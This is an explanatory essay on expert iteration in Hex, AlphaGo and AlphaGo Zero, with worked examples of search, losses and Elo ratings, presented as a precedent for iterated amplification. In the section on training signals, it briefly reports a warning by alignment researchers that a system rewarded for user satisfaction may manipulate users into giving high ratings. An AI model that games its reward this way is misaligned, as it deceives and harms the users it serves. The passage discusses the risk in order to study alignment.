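# Expert iteration and AlphaZero as precedents for capability amplification

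## Background: learning to act and the need for a training signal

Expert iteration is a way of training a neural network to make decisions. A slow search procedure uses the network to find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains to copy those moves, and the cycle repeats with the improved network inside the search. In 2017 the London company DeepMind described two game-playing programs built on this pattern: AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, and AlphaZero, which did so at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Both began with random play and the rules of the game. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed to them as a proof of concept for iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. In his proposal, a person working with copies of a model replaces the search.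 How much the programs support his proposal depends on how they learn. Explaining that requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from the results of its actions.

### Positions, moves and results

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all of these ideas. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) calls a board position a *state* and a move an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in a state, written $\pi(a|s)$. A beginner who marks any free square at random follows a policy, and so does an expert who never loses. The *reward* in this game is a number that arrives only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

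The *value* of a state is the average reward to expect from there on. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it $V^{\pi}(s)$, because it depends on the policy that both players follow afterwards. Take this position, with cross to move:

```
X O X
. O .
O X .
```

Three squares are free: the left edge, the right edge and the bottom corner. Suppose both players choose at random. A cross on the left edge always leads to a draw. A cross on the right edge or in the corner makes two in the right-hand column, and nought, playing at random, fails to block half the time, so each of those moves is worth 1/2. The position's value for cross is the average of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 1/3. If nought always blocks, every move leads to a draw and the value is 0. A *value function* assigns such a number to every state, and a learned value function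 estimates these numbers.

For perfect play, one can work these numbers out backwards from finished games, whose rewards are known. Each earlier position takes the highest value among its successors if cross is to move, and the lowest if nought is. This is easy in noughts and crosses because nine squares with three possible contents allow at most $3^9$, or 19,683, boards. The 361 points of a Go board allow up to about $10^{172}$, far too many to list. A Go program therefore needs a function that generalises from positions already encountered to new ones. In the systems discussed here, that function is a neural network.

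Working backwards also requires knowing exactly what follows from each move. A *simulator* is a program that supplies this knowledge, so that a player can try many continuations with little effort and undo them all. In a board game, the rules are a perfect simulator. AlphaZero's search uses them to compute the position that results from a sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and score it (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The rules also make *self-play* possible, in which a system generates its own training games by playing both sides. The opponent therefore improves at the same rate as the learner.

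### Learning from an expert

The quickest way to get a decent policy is usually to copy an existing one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating a proficient agent, called the expert. In the simplest case, each training example pairs a state with the action the expert took there, and the network is trained to give that action high probability. For noughts and crosses, one would collect a strong player's games and train the network to predict the player's move from each position. Because every example includes the action to imitate, training usually takes less time and computation than learning by trial and error.

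An apprentice that imitates an expert also copies the expert's mistakes. If the expert always answers a corner opening with a losing move on the edge, a faithful apprentice will too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say it is a common confusion to expect an imitator to outperform its expert. In general it is not meant to, they explain, and the methods that do so add some further mechanism. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this limit a performance "ceiling", which remains even if the imitation is perfect.

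An apprentice that learns by imitation can do slightly better than its expert. If the expert plays the right move four times in five and otherwise errs at random, an apprentice that always plays the expert's most frequent move will avoid the random errors. It has no way to avoid an error that the expert makes consistently.

An apprentice may not reach the expert's level, because demonstrations cover only some situations. One small mistake can take it into a position that the expert would never have entered, and without an example to follow, it is more likely to make another. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) identifies generalisation to unseen situations as the main difficulty of imitation. A standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which keeps consulting the expert during training about the positions that the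 apprentice reaches. This works only if the expert is available on demand, so it is practical with a search program but rarely with a grandmaster.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) provides some direct evidence about the human ceiling in Go. The researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves in games from the online server KGS. This network predicted human professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The experiment shows that skill at predicting human moves is distinct from skill at Go. It does not locate the ceiling exactly, since a bigger network or better game records might have made the human-trained player somewhat stronger.

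### Learning by trial and error

To outperform an expert, a learner needs information that the expert's demonstrations do not contain. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu, Bossens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a need to explore the environment and collect new data. Reinforcement learning starts from exploration and can work without an expert.

One of the oldest algorithms for training a policy network this way is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The network plays a game, drawing each move at random according to its own probabilities. At the end it receives the reward $R$. Then, for each move $a_t$ that it made in a state $s_t$, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ by the rule

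$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the last term is the direction of change that makes the move more probable. After a win, every move the winner made becomes a little more probable; after a loss, every move the loser made becomes a little less so. Over many games, moves that turn up more often in wins gain ground.

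Here the learner is not limited by an expert's skill, but the signal is very noisy. Suppose that in the position above cross takes the right edge, nought fails to block, and cross wins. The rule then reinforces all of cross's moves in that game and discourages all of nought's, whether or not each move was good. Separating good moves from bad requires averaging over many games. Suppose one move wins 51% of games and its rival 50%. After $n$ games with each, the standard error of the difference between the two measured win rates is about $0.71/\sqrt{n}$. For the true difference to be twice that error, $n$ has to be about 20,000, and that is only to compare two moves in one position. Practical versions reduce the noise, for example by subtracting the value function's estimate from the reward, so that a win from an already won position changes little.

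Noise is not the only problem. Anthony and colleagues point out that standard deep reinforcement learning relies on the network both to discover good plans and to generalise them, and the network picks its moves without lookahead. Such training often converges slowly and can get stuck. For example, a policy that has almost stopped opening in the centre plays hardly any games that could show how good a central opening is. Their method, expert iteration, uses search to discover good plans and trains the network to imitate what the search finds.

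### Measuring strength

Saying how much better one player is than another takes a scale, and the game-playing literature uses Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw 1/2. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, which most authors round to 75%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The 51% player of the example above is only 7 points stronger than an even opponent. (The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with the constant $e$ in place of 10. That would make a 200-point lead worth 62%, so it is evidently a slip.)

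In its 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, converts that 64–36 score to a rating lead of just 100 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in high-level chess compared with Go or shogi, so the same gap can mean different things in different games. Ratings also hold only within the pool of players who produced them. A program that gains 1,000 points against earlier versions of itself has become much better at beating those versions, but only games against other opponents can show how far the gain carries over.

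### Where the signal comes from

Learning by imitation requires an expert's answers, while learning by trial and error requires a reward. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call either one a training signal and sort tasks by where that signal can come from.

Sometimes an algorithm can compute the training signal. Games are the standard example, since a few lines of code can detect three noughts in a row. For other tasks, a person has to provide the signal by demonstrating the behaviour or judging it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of driving "well", which involves much more than avoiding collisions. For a third group of tasks, people can neither demonstrate the best behaviour nor reliably judge a proposed one. Designing a city's transit system is one such task. A person might be able to judge the results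 in the very long run, as when several years of growth figures follow an economic policy, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. In 2018, the three researchers knew of no general method for training a system to do such tasks much better than a human.

These classes differ in who or what can distinguish good behaviour from bad, not in how hard the tasks are to do. Getting computers to play Go well took decades of research, even though the game is trivial to score. Most adults can drive, but nobody has written down a complete formula for driving well.

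When a training signal is missing, training on something easier to measure can produce the wrong behaviour. Christiano and colleagues warn of this with the example of a system that serves the public and is rewarded for user-reported satisfaction. Satisfaction may track long-term benefit well enough at first, but a system that maximises it hard enough may manipulate its users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For tasks beyond human judgment, the risk that training will succeed at the wrong objective is therefore a greater concern than the risk that it will fail outright.

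Even an algorithmic training signal provides much less than a teacher would. The rules of Go determine who won, but not whether the eightieth move was good. In noughts and crosses, a program can evaluate every move by working backwards from finished games. That calculation is infeasible in Go, and before these programs the best available guidance came from human players, so it carried any limits in their play. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo "becomes its own teacher". This is puzzling if taken literally, because a system that already knew the better move would not need to be taught it. Can a system create a teacher better than itself, and what must be true of the task for that to work?

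## Expert iteration: a search teaches a network, and the network guides the search

A system that chooses better moves when it has more time can produce a teacher better than itself. Chess players learn this way too. They study a position slowly, work out which moves succeed, and later recognise good moves in similar positions during a fast game. David Barber's 2017 blog post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow* uses this comparison to explain expert iteration, which he, Anthony and colleagues had introduced that May. In their method, a tree search corresponds to slow study and a neural network to fast play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, uses a version of the same method.

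### The training loop

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of stones, White tries to do the same with the left and right edges, and exactly one of them always succeeds. The rules are simpler than Go's, but the strategy is deep and each position offers many moves.

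The loop starts with an initial apprentice $\hat\pi_0$ and an expert $\pi^*_0$, which is a search built around that apprentice. Round $i$ then has four steps:

1. The current apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays games against itself, and the program collects a set of positions $S_i$ from them.
2. The current expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from each position in $S_i$. The program stores each position with the expert's choice, which gives a dataset $D_i$.
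3. A network learns to predict the expert's choices in $D_i$ and becomes the new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$.
4. The program puts $\hat\pi_i$ inside the search, which gives a new expert $\pi^*_i$.

The apprentice plays the games in step 1, although the expert would play better, because the apprentice is much faster and its games reach the positions in which it will later have to choose moves. In Hex, the researchers took only one position from each game, because successive positions are so alike that they add little information. Most of the computing time goes into the searches in step 2, which are independent of one another and can be split among many computers.

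In this basic form, the apprentice learns from game results only indirectly, through the expert, whose search plays continuations to the end and applies the rules to see who won. This requires a simulator. One conference reviewer of the draft by Anthony and colleagues called that a drawback, since some trial-and-error learning methods don't need one.

Progress in each round is limited by how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it is built around, because the expert sets a rough upper bound on the next apprentice, and by how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. Suppose that search adds 200 Elo points to an apprentice and copying loses 120 of them, so that the new apprentice is 80 points stronger than the old one. Anthony and colleagues therefore argue that the expert and the apprentice have to be chosen together. A longer search, for example, makes the expert stronger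 but labels fewer positions in the same time, and a network trained on fewer examples copies the expert less accurately.

### How the search uses the network

The expert in Hex is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It stores a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position and plays the game to the end with quick, largely random moves. For every move $a$ that the simulation made from a stored position $s$, it then updates the number of simulations that have tried the move, $n(s,a)$, and their total reward, $r(s,a)$. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move from the root that the most simulations have tried.

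The strength of the search depends on how it chooses moves inside the tree. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each position as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may abandon the best one after some early bad luck. A gambler who plays them all equally wastes most of the money on bad machines. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), balances the two. In the form used for Hex, it picks the move with the highest value of

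$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c_b \sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $c_b$ sets the weight of exploration. The first term is the move's average reward so far. The second is large for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 visits to a position, move A has won 54 simulations out of 90 and move B has won 5 out of 10. With $c_b = 1$, A scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps losing, its score falls and the search returns to A.

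Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof doesn't cover short searches, which can choose a worse move than a good network would alone.

Plain MCTS starts each search with no idea of which moves are usually good, so it spends many simulations on hopeless ones. The apprentice supplies that knowledge as a bonus:

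$$\mathrm{UCT}_{\text{net}}(s,a) = \mathrm{UCT}(s,a) + w_a \, \frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Anthony and colleagues found that a weight of $w_a = 100$ worked well. If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 0.4, the move's bonus after 9 visits is 4, well above the maximum average reward of 1. The bonus falls to 0.4 after 99 visits and 0.01 after 3,999. The apprentice thus largely determines which moves the search tries first, and the simulation results gradually matter more. A strong move to which the apprentice gives a probability of only 0.001 never has a bonus above 0.1. The search can still find it, but only through the exploration term, which may take many simulations.

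### Copying the move or the visits

A finished search provides more information than the move it chose, because the visit counts also show how close the alternatives were. Anthony and colleagues compared two training targets. The first was the chosen move alone. If $a^*$ is the most visited move, the network learns by minimising

$$L_{\text{move}} = -\log \hat\pi(a^*|s)$$

The other target was the whole distribution of visits:

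$$L_{\text{visits}} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \hat\pi(a|s)$$

Two networks, one trained on each target, predicted the expert's moves with nearly equal error. But the network trained on visit counts was 50 Elo points stronger, plus or minus 13, which means it would win about 57% of games against the other.

This happens because the networks make different errors. For example, two positions might each have only two moves that matter. In the first, the visits split 51% to 49%, so the moves are about equally good. In the second, they split 99% to 1%. If the network gives the expert's move a probability of 0.1 and the other move 0.9 in both positions, the chosen-move loss is 2.30 in each, although the first error hardly matters and the second may lose the game. With the visit target, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by 0.53 in the first position and by 2.22 in the second. Training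 on visits therefore makes the network less accurate where the choice matters little and more accurate where it matters a lot. Counting how often the network predicts the expert's move does not reveal this difference.

The visit target also helps in the next round of the loop, because it teaches the apprentice which rejected moves came close to being chosen. The new search will use the apprentice's probabilities for every move, including those the current expert rejected.

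Next, the network trained on visits generated three more batches of positions for the same expert to label. This added about 120 Elo, and the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search that had taught it. The network evaluates each position only once, yet it matched a search of 10,000 simulations, at least on a small 9 by 9 board.

### The results in Hex

The researchers then put this network inside the search, which won 97% of its games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. A reviewer of the draft by Anthony and colleagues objected that evaluating a network makes each simulation slower, and asked for a comparison at equal time. The published paper reports a slowdown of about a factor of two. Doubling the simulations of plain MCTS takes roughly the same extra time, but the doubled version won only 56% of its games against plain MCTS with the original number.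 The network's guidance added about 600 Elo points, while the doubling added about 40.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error algorithm that the original AlphaGo used to improve its policy network. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network, and neither used a value function. Expert iteration produced stronger networks in less training time. It improved in every round, and repeated runs gave similar results. Versions that kept labels from earlier rounds did better than one that discarded them.

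Barber's post suggests a reason for the advantage over REINFORCE. In ordinary self-play, a move only has to beat one opponent, the network itself. MCTS tries many replies before choosing a move, so the apprentice in effect learns to play well against many opponents. This is plausible, but the experiment compared two complete methods and did not isolate that cause. Part of the advantage may come from the labels, which give the network a target for each position, whereas REINFORCE learns only from the result of a whole game.

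In a longer run, the researchers also trained the apprentice to estimate the value function, and the search used these estimates alongside its simulated games. Both the apprentice and the expert became stronger as a result. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts, which did use search. This could not have happened if the apprentices had only been approaching the level of a fixed expert.

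The researchers chose MoHex 1.0 as an outside opponent. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009. The program combines MCTS with much hand-built knowledge, including a procedure that proves certain moves inferior and removes them from the search. The expert-iteration player had learned from the rules alone. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75.3% of games against MoHex at 10,000 simulations, 59.3% against MoHex at 100,000, and 55.6% against MoHex with four seconds per move and its endgame solver on. In the last two matches, MoHex took more than six times as long per move as its opponent.

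The 59.3% score comes from a match of 162 games, in which the learned player played black once for each of the 81 possible opening moves. The standard error for that many games is about 4 percentage points, so 59.3% is good evidence of a real advantage. A score of 55.6% over a similar number of games would be much weaker evidence.

An appendix qualifies these results on the version of MoHex and the size of the board, and a footnote corrects an earlier claim about MoHex 2.0. Gao, Hayward and Mueller describe MoHex 2.0 as better than its predecessor and as the reigning Olympiad champion since 2013, mainly because of prior knowledge learned from expert game records. The beaten program, MoHex 1.0, was only the most recent champion available to the public, so Barber's post goes too far in calling it the best known machine Hex player. Tournaments also use boards larger than 9 by 9, and other researchers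 had already solved the 9 by 9 game, meaning they had found a winning strategy from the start.

A follow-up removed the first of these reservations. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) replaced MCTS with a search that stores no tree and instead adjusts part of the network during each game. Their player, trained from scratch by expert iteration, beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273 on the 9 by 9 board, using 800 simulations per move against MoHex's 10,000. They also found that adding MCTS to a trained network raised its rating by 269 points on a 13 by 13 board. Search therefore still helps on a larger board, but their player faced MoHex 2.0 only on the smaller one.

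### Earlier forms of the idea

Programs had learned from their own searches long before 2017. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a draughts program that scored a position as a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked those scores back to the current position. One version adjusted the weights to bring a position's direct score closer to the score found by looking ahead, then used the improved weights in its next search. A simpler version stored positions with their worked-back scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

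Samuel's program also had a form of self-play. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during each game, while its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. The program learned to score positions but had no policy to suggest moves to the search. It also chose its features from a list Samuel had written. The version that stored positions reached the level of a rather better-than-average novice.

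The general scheme behind these methods is *policy iteration*. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1997) describes it as repeating two steps, which are to compute the value of following the current policy and then to define a new policy that always takes the action with the best value. In the noughts-and-crosses position discussed earlier, where both players moved at random, one of cross's moves was worth 0 and the other two were worth 1/2, so the improved policy chooses one of those two. A procedure that improves a policy in this way is called a *policy improvement operator*. If a table can hold every state and the problem meets certain standard conditions, repeating the two steps is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy.

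Tesauro and Galperin made a single such improvement during play in backgammon. For each candidate move, their program simulated many games with random dice, using a base player to choose all later moves, then played the candidate with the best average result. One simple network lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon network, but only 0.01 with simulations added. On 800 test positions, simulation reduced the errors of three simple networks by factors of 3.2 to 3.9. It reduced TD-Gammon's own errors by a factor of 6.6, though Tesauro and Galperin are suspicious of that figure because TD-Gammon also supplied the data used to grade the moves. They were already investigating how to train the base player on the simulation results, which could in turn have improved the simulations, but they reported no results from this training.

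Expert iteration is an approximate form of policy iteration, with a network in place of the table. Its improvement step also goes further than Tesauro and Galperin's simulations, which improve only the first move and then follow the old policy. MCTS improves choices at later moves in the tree as well. In 2019, Anthony and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. Training with a search that improved only the first move produced a player that lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108. Training with MCTS produced the strongest raw networks of the methods they compared. Small differences between the searches compounded because each new network learned from a better or worse teacher than the one before.

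The other ancestor is DAgger, a remedy for imitators whose mistakes lead to further mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can accumulate under ordinary copying. If an apprentice errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the positions its expert visits, it may make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst case is 25 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.5 if errors did not compound.

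DAgger lets the apprentice act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state, adds the answers to the earlier data, and retrains the apprentice. When the expert can recover from the apprentice's mistakes within a few steps, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Anthony and colleagues note that the version of expert iteration that keeps its old labels becomes DAgger if expert improvement is removed. DAgger's expert stays the same however good the apprentice becomes.

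In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues used a search as a fixed expert of this kind in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*. The search, UCT, played Atari games well but took seconds to choose each action, far too slow for normal play. They ran it on seven games and trained a network to choose the same actions from the screen image. In their best version, a special case of DAgger, the partly trained network played and UCT labelled the situations the network reached. The network outscored the leading fast player of the time in every game except Pong, where both were nearly perfect. Under the same test conditions, however, it scored below UCT in all seven games. It averaged 215 points in Breakout, compared with 406 for UCT, and 670 in Space Invaders, compared with 2,354.

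The network also copied a consistent mistake. In the submarine game Seaquest, a player can earn a large reward by bringing six divers to the surface. This takes longer than the search could look ahead, so UCT did not deliberately rescue divers, and neither did the network. Guo and colleagues never put the network back into the search, so UCT looked no further ahead at the end of training than at the start. More data of the same kind could not have corrected the mistake, because every label came from a search that stopped before the reward.

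## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: search inside the training loop

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 also didn't train its move-proposing network on the results of search, though it used trained networks inside the search. AlphaGo Zero did so in 2017, starting from random play.

### The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on the KGS server, and predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then improved by trial and error, using the REINFORCE rule, as it played against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the original. A separate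 value network learned to predict the winner of games that the improved copy played against itself. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game, because a value network trained on complete human games had memorised their results. That network's squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

During a match, a Monte Carlo tree search combined these parts. The policy network suggested moves, and the search evaluated each new position using both the value network and a *rollout*, a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. That policy chose a move in 2 microseconds, versus 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it matched the human move only 24.2% of the time. The version that weighted the two estimates equally won at least 95% of games against versions with other weightings.

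The search played better with suggestions from the network that imitated humans than with suggestions from the stronger copy that had improved itself by trial and error. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas trial and error concentrates on the single best one. Training on visit counts, as in Hex, should reduce this problem because the counts also record the next-best moves.

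AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol, had larger networks. DeepMind trained its value network on fast games that AlphaGo played with search, and repeated this process several times. The policy network still did not learn from search, and the program still used rollouts and hand-designed board features.

### One network and a simpler search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network where AlphaGo Lee used two. The input is the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to move. The earlier boards matter because the rules forbid repeating a position. The output has two parts:

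$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The number $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A player who wins 68% of the time from a position should get a $v$ of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

Training begins with random weights $\theta$ and repeats the following cycle:

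1. The program plays games against itself. Before every move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position $s$, it stores the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends it adds the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move in $s$ won and −1 if that player lost.
3. The network adjusts its weights so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
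4. The search uses the new weights to play the next games.

Unlike in the Hex loop, the expert here plays the training games itself, so every search both chooses a move and labels a position.

Inside the search, each move $a$ from a stored position $s$ has a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the network gave it. At every position a simulation follows the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

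$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}} \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of exploration. Like the network's bonus in Hex, $U$ is higher for moves with a high prior and shrinks with each visit. Unlike that bonus, it also grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Its output $\mathbf{p}$ sets the priors for the moves from that position, and $v$ updates the average value of every move on the path to it, counted from the point of view of the player who made the move. AlphaGo Zero uses $v$, an estimate of how a well-played game would end, instead of playing rollouts, which give the true results of badly played games.

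After the last simulation, the visit counts at the root become probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. During training, the program samples the first 30 moves of each game with $\tau = 1$ for variety, then plays the most visited move on every turn.

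### Ten simulations by hand

Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the resulting positions have values of −0.2, +0.5 and 0.0 for the player choosing the move. The move with the highest prior is therefore slightly losing, and B is the best. To simplify the arithmetic, let $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, let $Q$ be 0 for a move with no visits, and let every visit to a move return the same value. (In a real search, later visits go deeper and return new values.) At first all three scores are 0, and the tie goes to the move with the highest prior.

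| Simulation | Visits so far | $Q+U$ for A | $Q+U$ for B | $Q+U$ for C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.100 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.295 | 0.641 | 0.141 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.406 | 0.615 | 0.173 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.200 | B | 1, 4, 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.224 | B | 1, 5, 0 |
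| 7 | 6 | 0.657 | 0.582 | 0.245 | A | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.417 | 0.588 | 0.265 | B | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.460 | 0.581 | 0.283 | B | 2, 7, 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.300 | B | 2, 8, 0 |

In the second simulation, for example, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.15, because its one visit returned a poor value and halved its bonus. B has no visits and scores 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.20, so the search tries B and finds the value of +0.5. By the seventh simulation, A's high prior has led the search to visit it again, and the value is again poor.

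The training target is therefore 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, whereas the network had assigned them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the network learned this target exactly, all ten simulations of the next search would go to B and the target after that would be 0, 1 and 0, which shows how quickly the loop strengthens a modest preference.

That is a danger for a move like C, which the search never tried. With the original priors, C would get its first visit in the 31st simulation, so a search of 1,600 simulations would reach it. But if C's prior were exactly 0, its $U$ would always be 0 too, and B's good value would always keep the search from trying C. A network never outputs exactly 0, but it can come close. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the root during training. Each prior becomes three-quarters of the network's probability plus one-quarter of a random one. If the random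 probabilities were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, C's prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.225, and the search would try C in the second simulation.

### What the search supplies and what the rules supply

The network learns by reducing a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the same visit-count loss that worked best in Hex. The third lightly penalises large weights ($c = 0.0001$), which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

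In the example, the second term is 1.36 before training, and with this target it cannot fall below 0.50. Training reduces it by changing the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. The change for each move is proportional to $\pi_a - p_a$, which is −0.5 for A, +0.6 for B and −0.1 for C.

For the first term, suppose the network gave this position a $v$ of 0.1. If the player to move goes on to win, the squared error is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. If that player loses, it is $(-1 - 0.1)^2 = 1.21$. A single result is a noisy target, but over many similar positions, the $v$ with the smallest average error is the average result.

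The search produces its own estimate of the position's value by averaging over its ten simulations: (2 × −0.2 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.36. This estimate is less noisy than a single game result, and it would be available without finishing the game. But it averages the network's own estimates, so it contains whatever errors they share, while the result $z$ does not.

So $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from the search and $z$ comes from the rules, which makes $z$ the external objective in the loss. Suppose the network's +0.5 is a mistake and B loses. The search would still favour B, and the second term would train the network to favour it more. The program would then play B often and lose, and $v$ would fall for the positions that follow B, so later searches would visit B less. This correction depends on finished games with a score.

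This division is not strict. The search also uses the rules directly, as its simulator, and some game results depend on the network's evaluation, because the program saves computation by resigning games that look clearly lost. To check those evaluations, it plays a tenth of its games to the end regardless and sets the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could have been won.

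At the start, $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are random, so the rules are the only source of information about good play. That information has to spread backwards from finished games to earlier positions, much as in the exact calculation for noughts and crosses, except that a network generalises between positions.

DeepMind supplied a little more than the rules. The network's structure matched the grid of the board, and training relied on the equivalence of rotated and reflected Go positions. The researchers had also tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. They gave the program no human games, strategic advice or list of bad moves to avoid. They even left out the basic restriction, built into all earlier programs, against filling in one's own safe territory.

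### Forty days of Go

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The network trained on positions sampled from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, both with search. It took over the generation of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. For two equal players, the standard error of a 400-game score is 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was two standard errors above an even score, which kept out most networks that were no stronger but scored well by chance.

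AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same conditions as that match, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A perfect score can't be converted to an exact Elo difference, but a player whose true chance of winning each game was below about 97% would be unlikely to achieve one.

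Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute most of the program's lead over its predecessor to the new training algorithm. The match between the two programs cannot establish this, because the network's design had also changed. To separate the two effects, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games and gave each the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600. Better network design could therefore account for a large part of AlphaGo Zero's lead.

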